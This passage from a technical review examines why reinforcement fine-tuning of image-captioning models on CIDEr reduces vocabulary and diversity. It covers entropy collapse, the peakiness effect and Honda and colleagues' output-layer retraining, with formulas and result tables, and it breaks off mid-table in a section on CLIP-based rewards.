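$$q_1^2 + q_2^2 - 2\, s_{12}\, q_1 q_2.$$

Two copies of "a dog on a beach" get a reward of zero, however good the caption is. Pairing that caption with "a wet dog on a beach" gives 0.23, and pairing it with "a wet shaggy dog on a beach" gives 0.20. The caption with "shaggy" has a much lower CIDEr score, but its greater difference from the plain caption makes up for most of the lower score.

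With two captions per set, Self-CIDEr diversity rose from about 0.2 for SCST to about 0.4, and average CIDEr also rose slightly. Larger sets gave more variety but made training more expensive, because each image needs more samples and the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the set size. The table shows the CIDEr score of a single caption from beam search and the score of the best of 20 sampled captions:

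| Training | Single caption | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed loss, λ = 10 | 117.4 | 156.8 |
| Set reward, 2 captions | 122.2 | 156.3 |
| Set reward, 3 captions | 121.6 | 165.6 |
| Set reward, 5 captions | 117.9 | 170.0 |
| Set reward, 7 captions | 112.4 | 168.4 |

The best of 20 captions sampled from the SCST model scored only 138.3 because the samples were so similar. Wang and Chan recommend sets of five, which gave the highest best-of-20 score, but wrong captions among the other 19 do not lower that score.

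Wang and Chan also say that the set reward raised the single-caption score from 111.4 for SCST to 122.2. The 111.4 appears to come from Rennie and colleagues' paper, and differences in set-up may account for much of the gap. The set reward improved accuracy only slightly over Wang and Chan's own SCST run, which is a fairer comparison.

The set reward compares only captions of the same image, so two similar photographs can still get the same set of captions. Like Self-CIDEr, the reward can also count a false statement as variety. For a blurry photograph of two children playing in a street, the model trained on sets of two nearly always described a man in a street with a kite. The model trained on sets of five gave more varied captions, including "a man walking with a person in a boat with an umbrella".

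## Why rare words disappear: explanations from 2019 to 2026

Training on CIDEr removed rare words from captions, even though the score gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones. In the example of the dog on the beach, "wet" had a weight of 4.61 and "on" a weight of 0.69.

Rare words may disappear for either of two reasons. The reward may favour common wording, in which case even a perfect learning procedure would produce common wording. Or the learning procedure may strengthen whatever the model already writes most often, in which case rare words would disappear even if the reward did not depend on wording. Most research that helps to separate these causes is about machine translation and about language models that solve mathematics problems.

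### When a rare word raises the score

The simplified calculation below is illustrative and does not come from the literature. It covers only single words and leaves out the length penalty. Suppose a caption could include one extra word, such as "wet", with weight $w$. The caption's other words have a combined squared length of $A$, and for now they match every reference perfectly. A share $q$ of the references also contain the extra word.

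If the caption includes the word, its cosine is 1 with the references that contain it. With the others it is $c = \sqrt{A/(A+w^2)}$, because the word lengthens the caption's vector without matching anything. If the caption leaves the word out, the two values change places. The average scores are

$$\text{include: } q + (1-q)\,c, \qquad \text{omit: } q\,c + (1-q),$$

and the difference between them is $(2q-1)(1-c)$. Since $c$ is less than 1, including the word pays only if more than half of the references contain it, whatever its weight. With $A = 20$, $w^2 = 49$ and $q = 0.2$, the caption scores 0.63 with the word and 0.91 without it. A higher weight makes a match worth more, but a miss then costs more by the same amount.

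Real captions match their references much less well. If the overlap between the other words is only a share $s$ of $A$, the word pays when $q$ is greater than

$$q^* = \frac{s}{1 + s + c\,(1-s)}.$$

| Match of the other words ($s$) | Threshold, very low weight | Threshold, $w^2 = 49$ | Threshold, very high weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 28% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 6% | 9% |

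As with sentence fragments, the threshold falls as the match gets worse, because the score of a poorly matching caption can't drop much further. But for a given match, a rarer word needs slightly more agreement than a common one.

CIDEr averages similarity over n-grams of four lengths, and the similarity varies greatly with length. The plain caption "a dog on a beach" had an average similarity of 0.83 for single words and 0.14 for four-word sequences. With the same $A$ and $w$, the formula gives a threshold of 43% for a single word and 9% for a four-word sequence. The 9% threshold is harder to meet than it looks, because a reference has to contain the same four words in the same order. Inserting an adjective also breaks up sequences that matched before.

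The threshold applies to each word separately, even when several words express the same fact. If 60% of people mention that the dog is wet, but divide evenly between "wet", "soaked" and "damp", each word appears in only 20% of the references. The model also has to choose its words without seeing the references, so training depends on how often people use a word across all the images that look alike to the model, even if one person used it for this image.

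The weight does help when a rare word replaces a common one. Suppose every reference contains either "bird", with a squared weight of 9, or "flamingo", with a squared weight of 49. If the other words match perfectly, the more popular word scores higher regardless of the weights. If only half of the other words match, "flamingo" scores higher once 41% of the references contain it. The extra weight can therefore favor the rare word when the two are similarly popular, but not when few people use the rare one.

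This is close to what Vedantam and colleagues intended. They wanted captions to leave out n-grams that the references do not contain. When they collected their own reference captions, they asked the writers for descriptions that others were also likely to give. They also told the writers that a good description should help someone pick out the image from similar ones, but CIDEr measures only how well a caption agrees with the references.

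### Frequent words before any reinforcement fine-tuning

If the reward alone can remove rare words, choosing sentences by an overlap score should also remove them, even when the model isn't trained on that score. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, chose translations this way from models trained only by cross-entropy. They sampled up to 100 translations of each sentence, used an overlap score to compare each one with all the others as references, and kept the one with the highest average score.

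Single random samples contained common and rare words in about the right proportions. The translations chosen for their overlap with the other samples contained too many common words and too few rare ones, although the bias was weaker than with beam search. Müller and Sennrich's explanation also applies to CIDEr. A rare word occurs in few of the other samples, so a sentence that contains it is less similar to them.

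The score also biased the length of the chosen translations. For German to French, human translations averaged 20.2 tokens (words or parts of words). Translations chosen with a version of the score that mainly penalises unmatched material averaged 18.0 tokens, and those chosen with a version that mainly rewards coverage averaged 20.9.

None of the scores in this experiment gives rare words extra weight as CIDEr does, so the experiment does not test CIDEr directly. But the simplified calculation suggests that this extra weight would change little. Although the random samples had natural word frequencies, they were the worst translations overall.

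Researchers disagree about how far models trained with cross-entropy are biased toward common words. Müller and Sennrich follow earlier work in which the model's probabilities were about right and beam search caused the excess of common words. Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022), in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, cite other work in which the probabilities themselves peak too strongly at common words.

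Frequent words have an advantage even if every probability is right. Suppose 40% of people call the animal in a photograph a "bird", and the other 60% name the species. If the model cannot distinguish between three possible species, it minimizes cross-entropy by giving "bird" a probability of 0.4 and each species 0.2. Greedy decoding then produces "bird" every time, although most people would have named the species. General words have this advantage because they fit many situations in which the more specific words would split the probability.

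### How slowly an unlikely word gains

Reinforcement fine-tuning starts from these probabilities, and the size of each update depends on them. Take a single choice of the next word. Word $i$ has logit $z_i$, probability $p_i$ and reward $r_i$, the average score of captions that continue with it. The expected reward is $\bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$. For a softmax, the derivative of $p_j$ with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$ if $i = j$ and $-p_i p_j$ otherwise. Therefore

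$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i} = p_i r_i - p_i \sum_j p_j r_j = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

and a step of size $\eta$ changes the logit by $\eta\, p_i (r_i - \bar r)$ on average. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, prove the same formula. The greedy baseline in SCST does not alter this average.

The factor $p_i$ is there because the model only learns about a word when it samples it. Suppose "wet" is the best continuation but starts with a probability of 1%. With $\eta = 1$, the average update is:

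| Next word | Reward | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.0 | 0.700 | +0.078 | 0.732 |
| brown | 0.6 | 0.290 | −0.084 | 0.258 |
| wet | 1.4 | 0.0100 | +0.005 | 0.0097 |

The reward for "wet" is 0.51 above the average and the reward for "dog" is only 0.11 above it, but the logit of "dog" rises 15 times as much, so the probability of "wet" falls. This happens even though the calculation has no noise and the reward is correctly highest for "wet".

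Without "brown", "wet" would slowly catch up. In a choice between these two words alone, with the same rewards and step size, the better word needs about 5 steps to reach a probability of 50% if it starts at 30%, about 135 if it starts at 1%, and almost 1,300 if it starts at 0.1%. Real training also has to estimate these averages from samples. If SCST samples one caption per image in each of 50 passes through the data, a word with a probability of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of appearing at that point in the caption. Training on other images can still make the word more likely, since the network uses the same weights for all of them.

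More training would not bring the variety back, because without a KL penalty or a similar term, the expected reward is highest when the model puts all the probability for each image on one caption. Perfect training would find the best-scoring caption, but in practice training may settle on one that scores fairly well and was likely from the start.

### A reward with no information

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested whether the learning procedure by itself makes likely words likelier. They gave every translation the same reward of 1, so the reward couldn't favor any translation over another.

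With a constant reward and no baseline, the average change in every logit is zero, but individual updates still change the logits. If a model gives "dog" 90% and "wet" 10%, nine out of ten updates raise "dog" a little and one raises "wet" a lot. A model samples from most contexts only a few times, so in most of them it samples only the likely word. Choshen and colleagues call the resulting rise in that word's probability the peakiness effect.

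They first simulated a single choice among 30,715 word pieces, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation model. After one update with the constant reward, the average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85. They then gave the correct piece a reward of 2, the ten pieces that started out most probable a reward of 1, and all others 0. The correct piece became the most probable within 100,000 updates only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates, which they estimate is about as many as real training involves.

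The starting position is often worse than that. Their translation model already ranked the correct piece first in about two thirds of contexts, but in about half of the rest it ranked the correct piece fourth or lower.

In the full experiment, on German-to-English translation, training with BLEU as the reward raised the BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73, and training with the constant reward raised it to 30.72. With the BLEU reward, the average entropy of the next-word distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Choshen and colleagues concluded that at least part of the gain from reinforcement learning might have nothing to do with the reward.

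Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, objected that this experiment tested only a model that had little left to learn. Like Choshen and colleagues, they trained models on data the models had already seen, but they also adapted a model to a new kind of text. The table gives BLEU with a beam of five and the rise in the average probability of the most likely token. Minimum risk training, in the last row, samples five translations and compares their rewards.

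| Training | BLEU, familiar text | Rise in top probability | BLEU, new text | Rise in top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | – | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 1% | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 25% | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward with average baseline | 34.40 | 28% | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 33% | 27.08 | 104% |

On the new text, the constant reward produced the most peaked distribution but did not improve BLEU, while an informative reward produced large gains of up to 6.7 points. This is good evidence that peaked distributions do not explain the improvement. But the distribution became more peaked in every run, including the successful ones, so the reply does not refute the peakiness effect itself.

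Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that unlikely words can rise in rank. Sampling at a higher temperature moved more of the correct words out of the lowest ranks, and so did using a baseline, which lets training lower the probability of bad samples. On familiar text, a temperature of 1.2 reduced the rise in the top probability from 25% to 17% and lowered BLEU by only 0.09 points. On new text, it lowered BLEU by about one point.

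Captioning resembles the familiar-text setting in that SCST uses the same images and captions as cross-entropy training. But the gains in captioning are much larger, and when Rennie and colleagues compared four rewards, each score was highest for the model trained on it. An effect independent of the reward could not produce that pattern. An SCST model would also learn nothing from a constant reward, because the sampled and greedy captions would always score the same. For captioning, the useful part of Choshen and colleagues' work is the simulation with an informative reward, in which the best word remained improbable because its initial probability was too low.

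### Entropy collapse in language models

Researchers now train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding tasks. A correct answer earns a reward even if its wording resembles nothing a person wrote. So if these models still lose variety, a reward for n-gram overlap is not the cause.

Cui and colleagues trained 11 language models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in this way, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Entropy fell steeply at the start of every run and then kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

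They explain the fall with the formula for the logits. Writing $a_i = r_i - \bar r$ for how far a word's reward is above the average, the entropy $H$ of the choice changes in one step by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \operatorname{Cov}_{i \sim p}\big(\log p_i,\; p_i\, a_i\big).$$

Entropy falls if likely words tend to have above-average rewards and unlikely words below-average ones. It tends to rise if an unlikely word has an above-average reward or a likely word has a below-average one. In the example with "dog", "brown" and "wet", the covariance is positive and entropy falls from 0.65 to 0.62 in one step, even though the least likely word has the highest reward. When Cui and colleagues measured both sides of the formula while training a model with 7 billion parameters, the curves had very similar shapes and the covariance stayed positive throughout.

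Collapse therefore depends on the starting model being good enough that its likely answers are mostly its better ones. Captioning models also meet this condition, since most captions sampled early in SCST scored below the greedy caption.

Theorem proving gives an even cleaner test, because a proof checker accepts every valid proof and rejects everything else. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train a model to write proofs for the proof checker Lean. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. For 800 theorems, they ranked the sampled proofs by their probability under the starting model and checked which valid ones had become more probable after training. Training usually raised the probability of the most probable valid proofs but almost never that of the least probable, although all had earned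 the same reward.

With 1 to 16 attempts, the trained model found a proof more often than the starting model. With hundreds of attempts, the starting model did better because it still produced unusual proofs.

He and colleagues then reduced the reward for a valid proof by up to 25%, depending on how probable it was compared with the other samples. This reversed the bias in one of their settings, and the model gained more unlikely proofs than likely ones. During one pass through 9,600 training theorems, the starting model solved 7,707 without further training, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the best version with the new reward solved 8,065. That version also had a stronger KL penalty and took more optimisation steps on each batch, so the difference can't all be attributed to the new reward. He and colleagues report that the stronger penalty alone did not help much.

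They think the optimiser causes the bias towards likely proofs, since the GRPO objective itself does not favour them. The softmax example shows one way this can happen. A word can earn an above-average reward and still lose probability because a likelier word gains faster.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) link entropy to variety more directly in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. In their experiments on a mathematics model, lower entropy went with less diverse answers, and training on less diverse problems generally lowered entropy. The model became more confident in both right and wrong answers, and the gap in confidence between them narrowed. Rennie and colleagues' captioning models had also become more confident in some wrong captions.

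Unlike SCST, GRPO limits how far a probability can change in relative terms, usually to 20% per batch. This can favor words that are already likely, because a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a word at 90% never reaches the limit. Jin and colleagues found that raising the upper limit to 28% prevented the collapse. This effect cannot explain the narrower vocabulary of captions trained with SCST. But entropy also fell when Jin and colleagues removed the limits altogether, and Cui and colleagues used no such limit when they tested the covariance formula.

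The studies disagree about whether models must lose variety to perform better. Cui and colleagues fitted performance to a simple function of entropy, $R = -a e^{H} + b$, and concluded that models gain reward by losing entropy until none is left. They add that the relation may not hold for other models and training data. Jin and colleagues switched on an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Accuracy on a set of competition problems then rose higher than without the bonus, while entropy stayed near its starting level, so at least in that case, most of the variety lost without the bonus had not improved accuracy.

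They also traced the collapse mainly to updates that make successful answers more probable. *CoRPO* (2025) describes related work in which reinforcing only correct answers reduced diversity, while penalising only wrong answers improved results for any number of attempts. It is doubtful that these findings apply to SCST, where most early updates are penalties, often on captions with unlikely words. By the covariance formula, penalising unlikely words also lowers entropy, as when "wet" lost probability to "dog" in the earlier worked update.

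### Peaked models and small vocabularies

Entropy collapse explains why ten captions sampled for one photograph are nearly identical, but it does not by itself explain the small vocabulary or why similar photographs get the same caption. A model could give each image one caption with near certainty and still use thousands of different words, if each caption named what was unusual about its image. A fuller explanation also has to show why the most probable caption is so often a general one.

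Honda and colleagues trace the loss of rare words to the starting model. In their account, cross-entropy training gives frequent words the highest probabilities, and reinforcement fine-tuning then samples and rewards mostly those words, which makes rare words even less probable. They were the first to combine these two findings for captioning. Their explanation concerns the learning procedure and would apply to any reward that does not strongly favour rare words.

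The reward must also play a part, because Luo and colleagues' retrieval reward brought colours back into the captions with the same training method. Sampling could still produce colour words, but under CIDEr alone they raised the score too rarely to be worth including.

Captions written by people also provide evidence about the reward, because no learning procedure produced them. Honda and colleagues scored one human caption per image against the remaining references and got a CIDEr score of 88.4, compared with 127.7 for a Transformer trained on CIDEr. The human captions contained more than twice as many words found in none of the references as the Transformer's captions did, and those words were much rarer on average.

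## Testing the explanation by restoring rare words, 2022

Honda and colleagues suspected that the missing rare words also explain why CIDEr-trained models give similar photographs the same caption. To test this, they taught models that had already been trained to use rare words again and checked whether the captions became more specific.

### Four photographs with one caption

To show that models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning sample mostly frequent words, Honda and colleagues drew five captions per COCO training image from a Transformer trained with cross-entropy and from one trained on CIDEr. They sorted the 9,486 words in the dictionary by their frequency in human captions, split the list into 200 groups of about 47 words, and plotted how often people and each model used the words in each group. The CIDEr-trained model used words from the most frequent groups much more than people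 or the cross-entropy model did. Two older attention models, Att2in and UpDown, showed the same pattern.

The plot confirms the shift towards frequent words but not its cause. A reward that favours common wording could produce the same plot even if the model often sampled rare words.

In one example, the CIDEr-trained Transformer described four different photographs as "a group of boats sitting in the water". After retraining, Honda and colleagues got these captions for the same photographs:

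- "a body of water with boats on it"
- "a black and white photo of boats docked at a pier"
- "many small boats tied together at night"
- "a row of small boats tied to a dock"

The CIDEr-trained model had not used "docked" or "tied" in any caption during evaluation. Honda and colleagues conclude that it had to ignore such details because the words for them were outside its working vocabulary. This can't explain every omission, since "black" and "white" are very common words in captions. The first new caption is also no more specific than the old one.

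### What CIDEr training cost three models

The main experiments used published CIDEr-trained versions of Att2in, UpDown and the Transformer. For comparison, Honda and colleagues trained each design with cross-entropy alone, keeping the other settings the same. The table gives the results on the usual 5,000 test images, with one caption per image generated using a beam size of five. R@1 again measures how distinctive the captions are.

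| Model and training | Different words | Different captions | CIDEr | R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att2in, cross-entropy | 689 | 2,845 | 110.7 | 19.0 |
| Att2in, CIDEr | 445 | 2,524 | 117.4 | 16.3 |
| UpDown, cross-entropy | 878 | 3,126 | 109.2 | 21.8 |
| UpDown, CIDEr | 577 | 3,103 | 122.7 | 21.1 |
| Transformer, cross-entropy | 935 | 3,599 | 112.2 | 26.5 |
| Transformer, CIDEr | 753 | 3,433 | 127.7 | 26.6 |

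CIDEr training reduced the vocabulary by about a third in the two older models and by a fifth in the Transformer. Discriminativeness clearly fell only in Att2in, where R@1 dropped by 2.7 points (about 135 captions). It dropped by 0.7 points (about 35 captions) in UpDown and rose by 0.1 in the Transformer. Honda and colleagues evaluated each model in a single run, so differences this small may be due to chance.

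A smaller vocabulary therefore doesn't always make captions less distinctive. CIDEr training may help the retrieval model by making captions more accurate, which would offset some of the harm from the lost words. If so, restoring the words while keeping the accuracy should raise R@1 above its level after either kind of training.

### Retraining only the output layer

At each step, the output layer of a captioning model uses the network's internal state $h$, a list of numbers, to compute a score for every word in the dictionary,

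$$s = W^\top h + b,$$

where $W$ holds a list of weights for each word and $b$ a single number for each word.

Honda and colleagues retrained only $W$ and $b$, for one pass through the training data. They took the idea from long-tail classification, which deals with categories of very unequal size and where researchers had improved results for rare categories by retraining only the last layer on balanced data. Honda and colleagues used the human captions because a CIDEr-trained model's own samples contain too few rare words.

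Their simpler method, plain fine-tuning, minimises the usual cross-entropy loss. The second method, weighted fine-tuning, multiplies the retrained model's probabilities $p$ by those of a frozen copy of the CIDEr-trained model, $p_0$, before computing the loss:

$$p_{\text{comb}}(w) = \frac{p(w)\, p_0(w)^{\gamma}}{\sum_v p(v)\, p_0(v)^{\gamma}}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets the weight of the frozen copy in the combined probability. Suppose the CIDEr-trained model gives "dog" a probability of 0.90, "brown" 0.09 and "wet" 0.01. At the start, both copies give the same probabilities, so with $\gamma = 1$ the combined probability is 0.99 for "dog" and 0.0001 for "wet". Including the frozen copy lowers the loss from 0.11 to 0.01 if the human caption continues with "dog", and raises it from 4.6 to 9.0 if the caption continues with "wet".

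The size of the gradient for the correct word's score is one minus the word's combined probability. The weighting lowers this from 0.10 to 0.01 for "dog" but raises it only from 0.99 to almost 1 for "wet". At first, it therefore works mainly by reducing how much the model learns from words that are already likely. As training continues, it also keeps raising the scores of initially unlikely words after plain fine-tuning would have slowed down.

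With a perfect fit, the combined probabilities would equal the frequencies with which people use each word. The retrained model's own probabilities would then be proportional to those frequencies divided by $p_0^{\gamma}$. The table shows the result for the three words if people use them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time:

| Next word | People | Frozen model | Retrained model, γ = 0.1 | Retrained model, γ = 1 |
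|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 70% | 90% | 63% | 6% |
| brown | 20% | 9% | 23% | 17% |
| wet | 10% | 1% | 14% | 77% |

With $\gamma = 1$, the retrained model on its own would greatly overuse "wet". This calculation is only illustrative, because one pass over one layer will not give a perfect fit, but it suggests why Honda and colleagues found decoding unstable when they left out the frozen copy. One of their two solutions trains with $\gamma = 0.1$ and decodes with the retrained model alone. The other trains with $\gamma = 1$ and decodes with the combined probabilities.

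On a single graphics card, plain fine-tuning of the Transformer took about 7 minutes and weighted fine-tuning about 11, compared with 81 hours for the original CIDEr training. Both methods need a CIDEr-trained model to start from, but many such models were already available. Keeping the original output layer also lets a user switch between general and detailed captions.

### More words and more distinctive captions

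The table compares the two methods with earlier remedies applied to the Transformer. Joint training mixes the CIDEr and cross-entropy losses, as Wang and Chan had done.

| Method | Different words | Different captions | CIDEr | R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr training | 753 | 3,433 | 127.7 | 26.6 |
| Nucleus sampling | 1,053 | 3,751 | 123.7 | 26.9 |
| Joint training | 1,083 | 3,491 | 123.8 | 27.3 |
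| CIDErBtw | 837 | 3,609 | 128.2 | 27.7 |
| Entailment weighting | 876 | 3,744 | 129.1 | 29.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 1,458 | 3,959 | 118.7 | 30.6 |
| Weighted fine-tuning | 1,776 | 4,274 | 103.1 | 32.5 |
| Weighted, combined decoding | 1,964 | 4,373 | 107.3 | 33.5 |

Weighted fine-tuning more than doubled the vocabulary and raised R@1 by 5.9 points, but CIDEr fell by 24.6. Average caption length barely changed, from 9.2 words to 9.1. The comparison slightly favours the new methods, because Honda and colleagues chose those methods' settings by R@1 on the validation images but used the published settings for CIDErBtw and entailment weighting. Entailment weighting was the only method that raised R@1 by more than three points without lowering CIDEr.

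The gain in R@1 also shows that CIDEr training had not erased the details from the network. Only the output layer changed, so the internal states must still have contained information that distinguished one photograph from another.

Plain fine-tuning even beat cross-entropy training alone on all three measures. The Transformer trained only with cross-entropy used 935 words and had an R@1 of 26.5 and a CIDEr score of 112.2. Both models finished training on the same human captions with the same loss, so the earlier CIDEr training seems to have improved the rest of the network. Honda and colleagues do not test this.

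The two older models gained as well. In Att2in, plain fine-tuning raised the vocabulary from 445 to 880 and R@1 from 16.3 to 20.1, while CIDEr fell by only 2.0 points. In UpDown, weighted fine-tuning raised the vocabulary from 577 to 1,479 and R@1 from 21.1 to 26.0, but CIDEr fell by 20.9 points. For Att2in, however, Luo and colleagues' retrieval reward scored higher than the best version of weighted fine-tuning on both R@1 (21.6 versus 21.1) and CIDEr (114.2 versus 109.3).

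Honda and colleagues also tried VinVL, a stronger model pre-trained at large scale on images and text. Plain fine-tuning raised its vocabulary from 1,126 to 1,834 and its R@1 from 36.1 to 39.2, but lowered its CIDEr from 140.9 to 126.0. Weighting raised R@1 by at most a further 0.4 points.

### Is vocabulary the bottleneck?

Honda and colleagues call the small vocabulary a severe bottleneck for discriminativeness. The improvements support this, but extra words help only if the model uses them for the right images, so R@1 does not always rise in proportion to the number of words. Nucleus sampling gave the Transformer 300 more words and raised R@1 by only 0.3 points, while entailment weighting added 123 words and raised R@1 by 3.2 points.

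Another comparison supports this distinction. Honda and colleagues made the words' weights in the output layer more similar in size, which partly corrects a bias towards frequent words without further training. The Transformer's vocabulary grew to 1,027 words, but R@1 fell slightly, to 26.1. Retraining the layer with focal loss, which reduces the loss for words the model already predicts confidently, gave 1,523 words and an R@1 of 31.2. That is better than plain fine-tuning and not far behind the weighted version.

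A model can also write distinctive captions with a small vocabulary. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022), Cho, Yoon and colleagues trained a captioning model with a grammar score and a reward from CLIP, a network that measures how well a text matches an image. When Honda and colleagues tested this model, it had an R@1 of 44.2 but used only 952 different words, compared with 1,174 for a comparable cross-entropy model. Its captions had more room for detail because they averaged 13.0 words, compared with 9.5 for a CIDEr-trained version.

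Adding weighted fine-tuning with combined decoding to the CLIP-trained model raised R@1 slightly, to 45.5, and CIDEr from 74.1 to 82.5. Longer captions and a larger vocabulary therefore seem to be partly separate ways to make captions more distinctive.

The experiments give weaker evidence about why CIDEr training removes rare words. Retraining replaces both the model's samples and the CIDEr reward with human captions, so it can't separate their effects. But if rare words had disappeared only because the model never sampled them, restoring them should not usually lower CIDEr. The large drops suggest that the reward also discourages many of these words. The drop of just 2.0 points for Att2in suggests that some rare words lower CIDEr only slightly, and a model may leave those out because it seldom samples them.

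### Whether the captions became worse

Honda and colleagues argue that the fall of 24.6 CIDEr points mainly reflects correct words that are missing from the references, although a fall that large would normally indicate a much worse model. They counted the words in each model's captions that appeared in none of the image's reference captions, and looked up those words' frequency ranks in the training captions, where rank 1 is the most frequent word.

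| Captions from | Words in no reference | Average frequency rank | CIDEr | CLIP-Score | RefCLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr training | 7,824 | 130 | 127.7 | 75.0 | 81.3 |
| Cross-entropy only | 10,661 | 166 | 112.2 | 74.8 | 80.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 9,397 | 296 | 118.7 | 75.6 | 81.5 |
| Weighted fine-tuning | 11,930 | 380 | 103.1 | 75.8 | 81.2 |
| Weighted, combined decoding | 11,673 | 461 | 107.3 | 76.1 | 81.5 |
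| People | 17,963 | 816 | 88.4 | 77.7 | 82.0 |

Roughly one in six words from the CIDEr-trained Transformer had no match in the references, compared with one in four after weighted fine-tuning. The cross-entropy model had almost as many unmatched words as the fine-tuned model, but they were much more common words. A correct rare word is often missing from five references, whereas an unmatched common word is more likely to be an error.

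The human captions show the same pattern more strongly. Each human caption had about four references to match instead of five, which makes unmatched words somewhat more likely. Having fewer references should affect the CIDEr score much less, because CIDEr averages over the references.

CLIP-Score measures how well a caption fits its image according to CLIP, and RefCLIPScore also takes the reference captions into account. Human captions have the highest scores on both metrics in the table, and fine-tuning changes the models' scores little. This favours Honda and colleagues' reading, but the differences between models are small. Even before fine-tuning, VinVL had a RefCLIPScore of 83.3, higher than the human captions, so RefCLIPScore is not a full measure of quality either.

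Two other scores are less useful here because the human captions ranked below every model on both in the main comparison. TIGEr, which compares how the words of the candidate and the references relate to regions of the image, barely changed, from 75.0 to 74.8. An improved version of BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a caption with the references, fell from 45.1 to 43.3.

Honda and colleagues also published examples in which CIDEr fell sharply although they considered the new caption correct. The score fell from 133.3 for "a dog laying on top of a couch" to 38.7 for "a dog curled up asleep on a cushion". None of the five references contained any of the new words. In another example, it fell from 172.2 for "a herd of cows grazing in a field of grass" to 74.0 for "a herd of cattle grazing on a dry grass field", even though two of the five references described the grass or field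 as dry.

Repetition did not cause the lower scores. After weighted fine-tuning, the average share of repeated n-grams in a caption fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, close to the 2.4% in human captions. The method avoids the problem of repetition that high retrieval weights had caused.

These results do not show how many of the unmatched words were correct. In his doctoral dissertation, *Broadening the Coverage of Scenes and Descriptions towards Versatile Image Captioning*, Honda (2023) lists a manual check of correct words missing from the references as future work.

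The most direct evidence on quality is a small study in which five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated the captions for each of 50 test images from 1 to 5. To rate discriminativeness, they compared each caption with the CIDEr-trained Transformer's caption, and a 3 meant that both gave the same amount of characteristic information.

| Captions from | Discriminativeness | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
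| CIDEr training | 3.00 (fixed) | 4.42 | 4.83 |
| Weighted fine-tuning | 3.34 | 4.45 | 4.84 |
| Entailment weighting | 3.18 | 4.54 | 4.76 |

Both gains in discriminativeness were statistically significant, but none of the differences from the CIDEr-trained model in correctness or fluency was. The study is too small to rule out a modest loss of quality, but it shows no sign of a loss as large as the drop in CIDEr would suggest. The first column measures how much characteristic detail the workers saw in the captions, not how well the captions would identify an image in practice, because the workers did not have to pick the image out from similar ones.

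### Rare words that are less specific

Fine-tuning for rare words can also make a caption vaguer. Weighted fine-tuning changed "a sheep laying on the grass in a field" to "an animal that is laying down on some grass". The word "animal" applies to far more photographs than "sheep", but it is rarer in captions because most people use the specific name. In other examples, "man" became "person", and a living room's couch and table became "white furniture", though that caption also added a mention of the red walls.

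The method cannot distinguish informative rare words from vague ones, because its loss depends only on the human captions and the frozen model's confidence. Honda and colleagues suggest using a thesaurus that records which words are more general than others. A retrieval reward handles this better in principle, since a caption that used "animal" would make it harder to tell a photograph of a sheep from one of a cow.

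All the experiments used COCO's everyday photographs and English captions. Honda and colleagues expect the method to work for machine translation, summarisation and dialogue, but did not test it on those tasks. According to the dissertation, they also did not check whether the new captions help in practical uses such as image search or answering questions about images.

In *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (2024), Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues similarly write that a CIDEr reward often reduces the semantic richness of captions.

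Chaffin, Kijak and Claveau (2024), in *Distinctive Image Captioning*, train on human captions as well as the model's own samples during reinforcement fine-tuning. Their reward measures how well a caption matches its image, and they give more weight to human captions that match better. The model can therefore learn from rare words that it would almost never sample.

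## Rewards from models that compare text and image, 2022 to 2026

Because CIDEr penalises correct details that the references lack, some researchers from 2022 onwards replaced the references with a neural network that compares the caption with the image. Later rewards came from language models that answer questions from a caption or judge its quality. Each reward brought back details that CIDEr training had removed, but captioning models could also raise each one in ways that made their captions worse.

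### CLIP similarity as the reward

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for a text. Its developers trained them on 400 million images and their accompanying texts, so that the vector of an image lies closer to that of its own text than to those of other texts. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho and colleagues used this similarity as the reward for a caption $c$ of an image $I$:

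$$\text{CLIP-S}(I, c) = 2.5 \times \max\big(\cos(v_I, v_c),\, 0\big).$$

$v_I$ and $v_c$ are the two vectors, and the factor 2.5 only rescales the score. Captions from a cross-entropy model scored 0.758 on average, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.30. In the example of the dog on the beach, "shaggy" could raise this score even though no reference contains it, if CLIP associates the word with what the photograph shows.

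The training followed SCST, except that it compared the greedy caption with one from beam search instead of a random sample. The table shows the results on the usual COCO test images, except for the last column, which uses a separate set of 1,000 images. Human annotators listed background words for these images, and the column gives the share of those words that the captions contained.

| Training | CIDEr | CLIP-S | R@1 | Background words |
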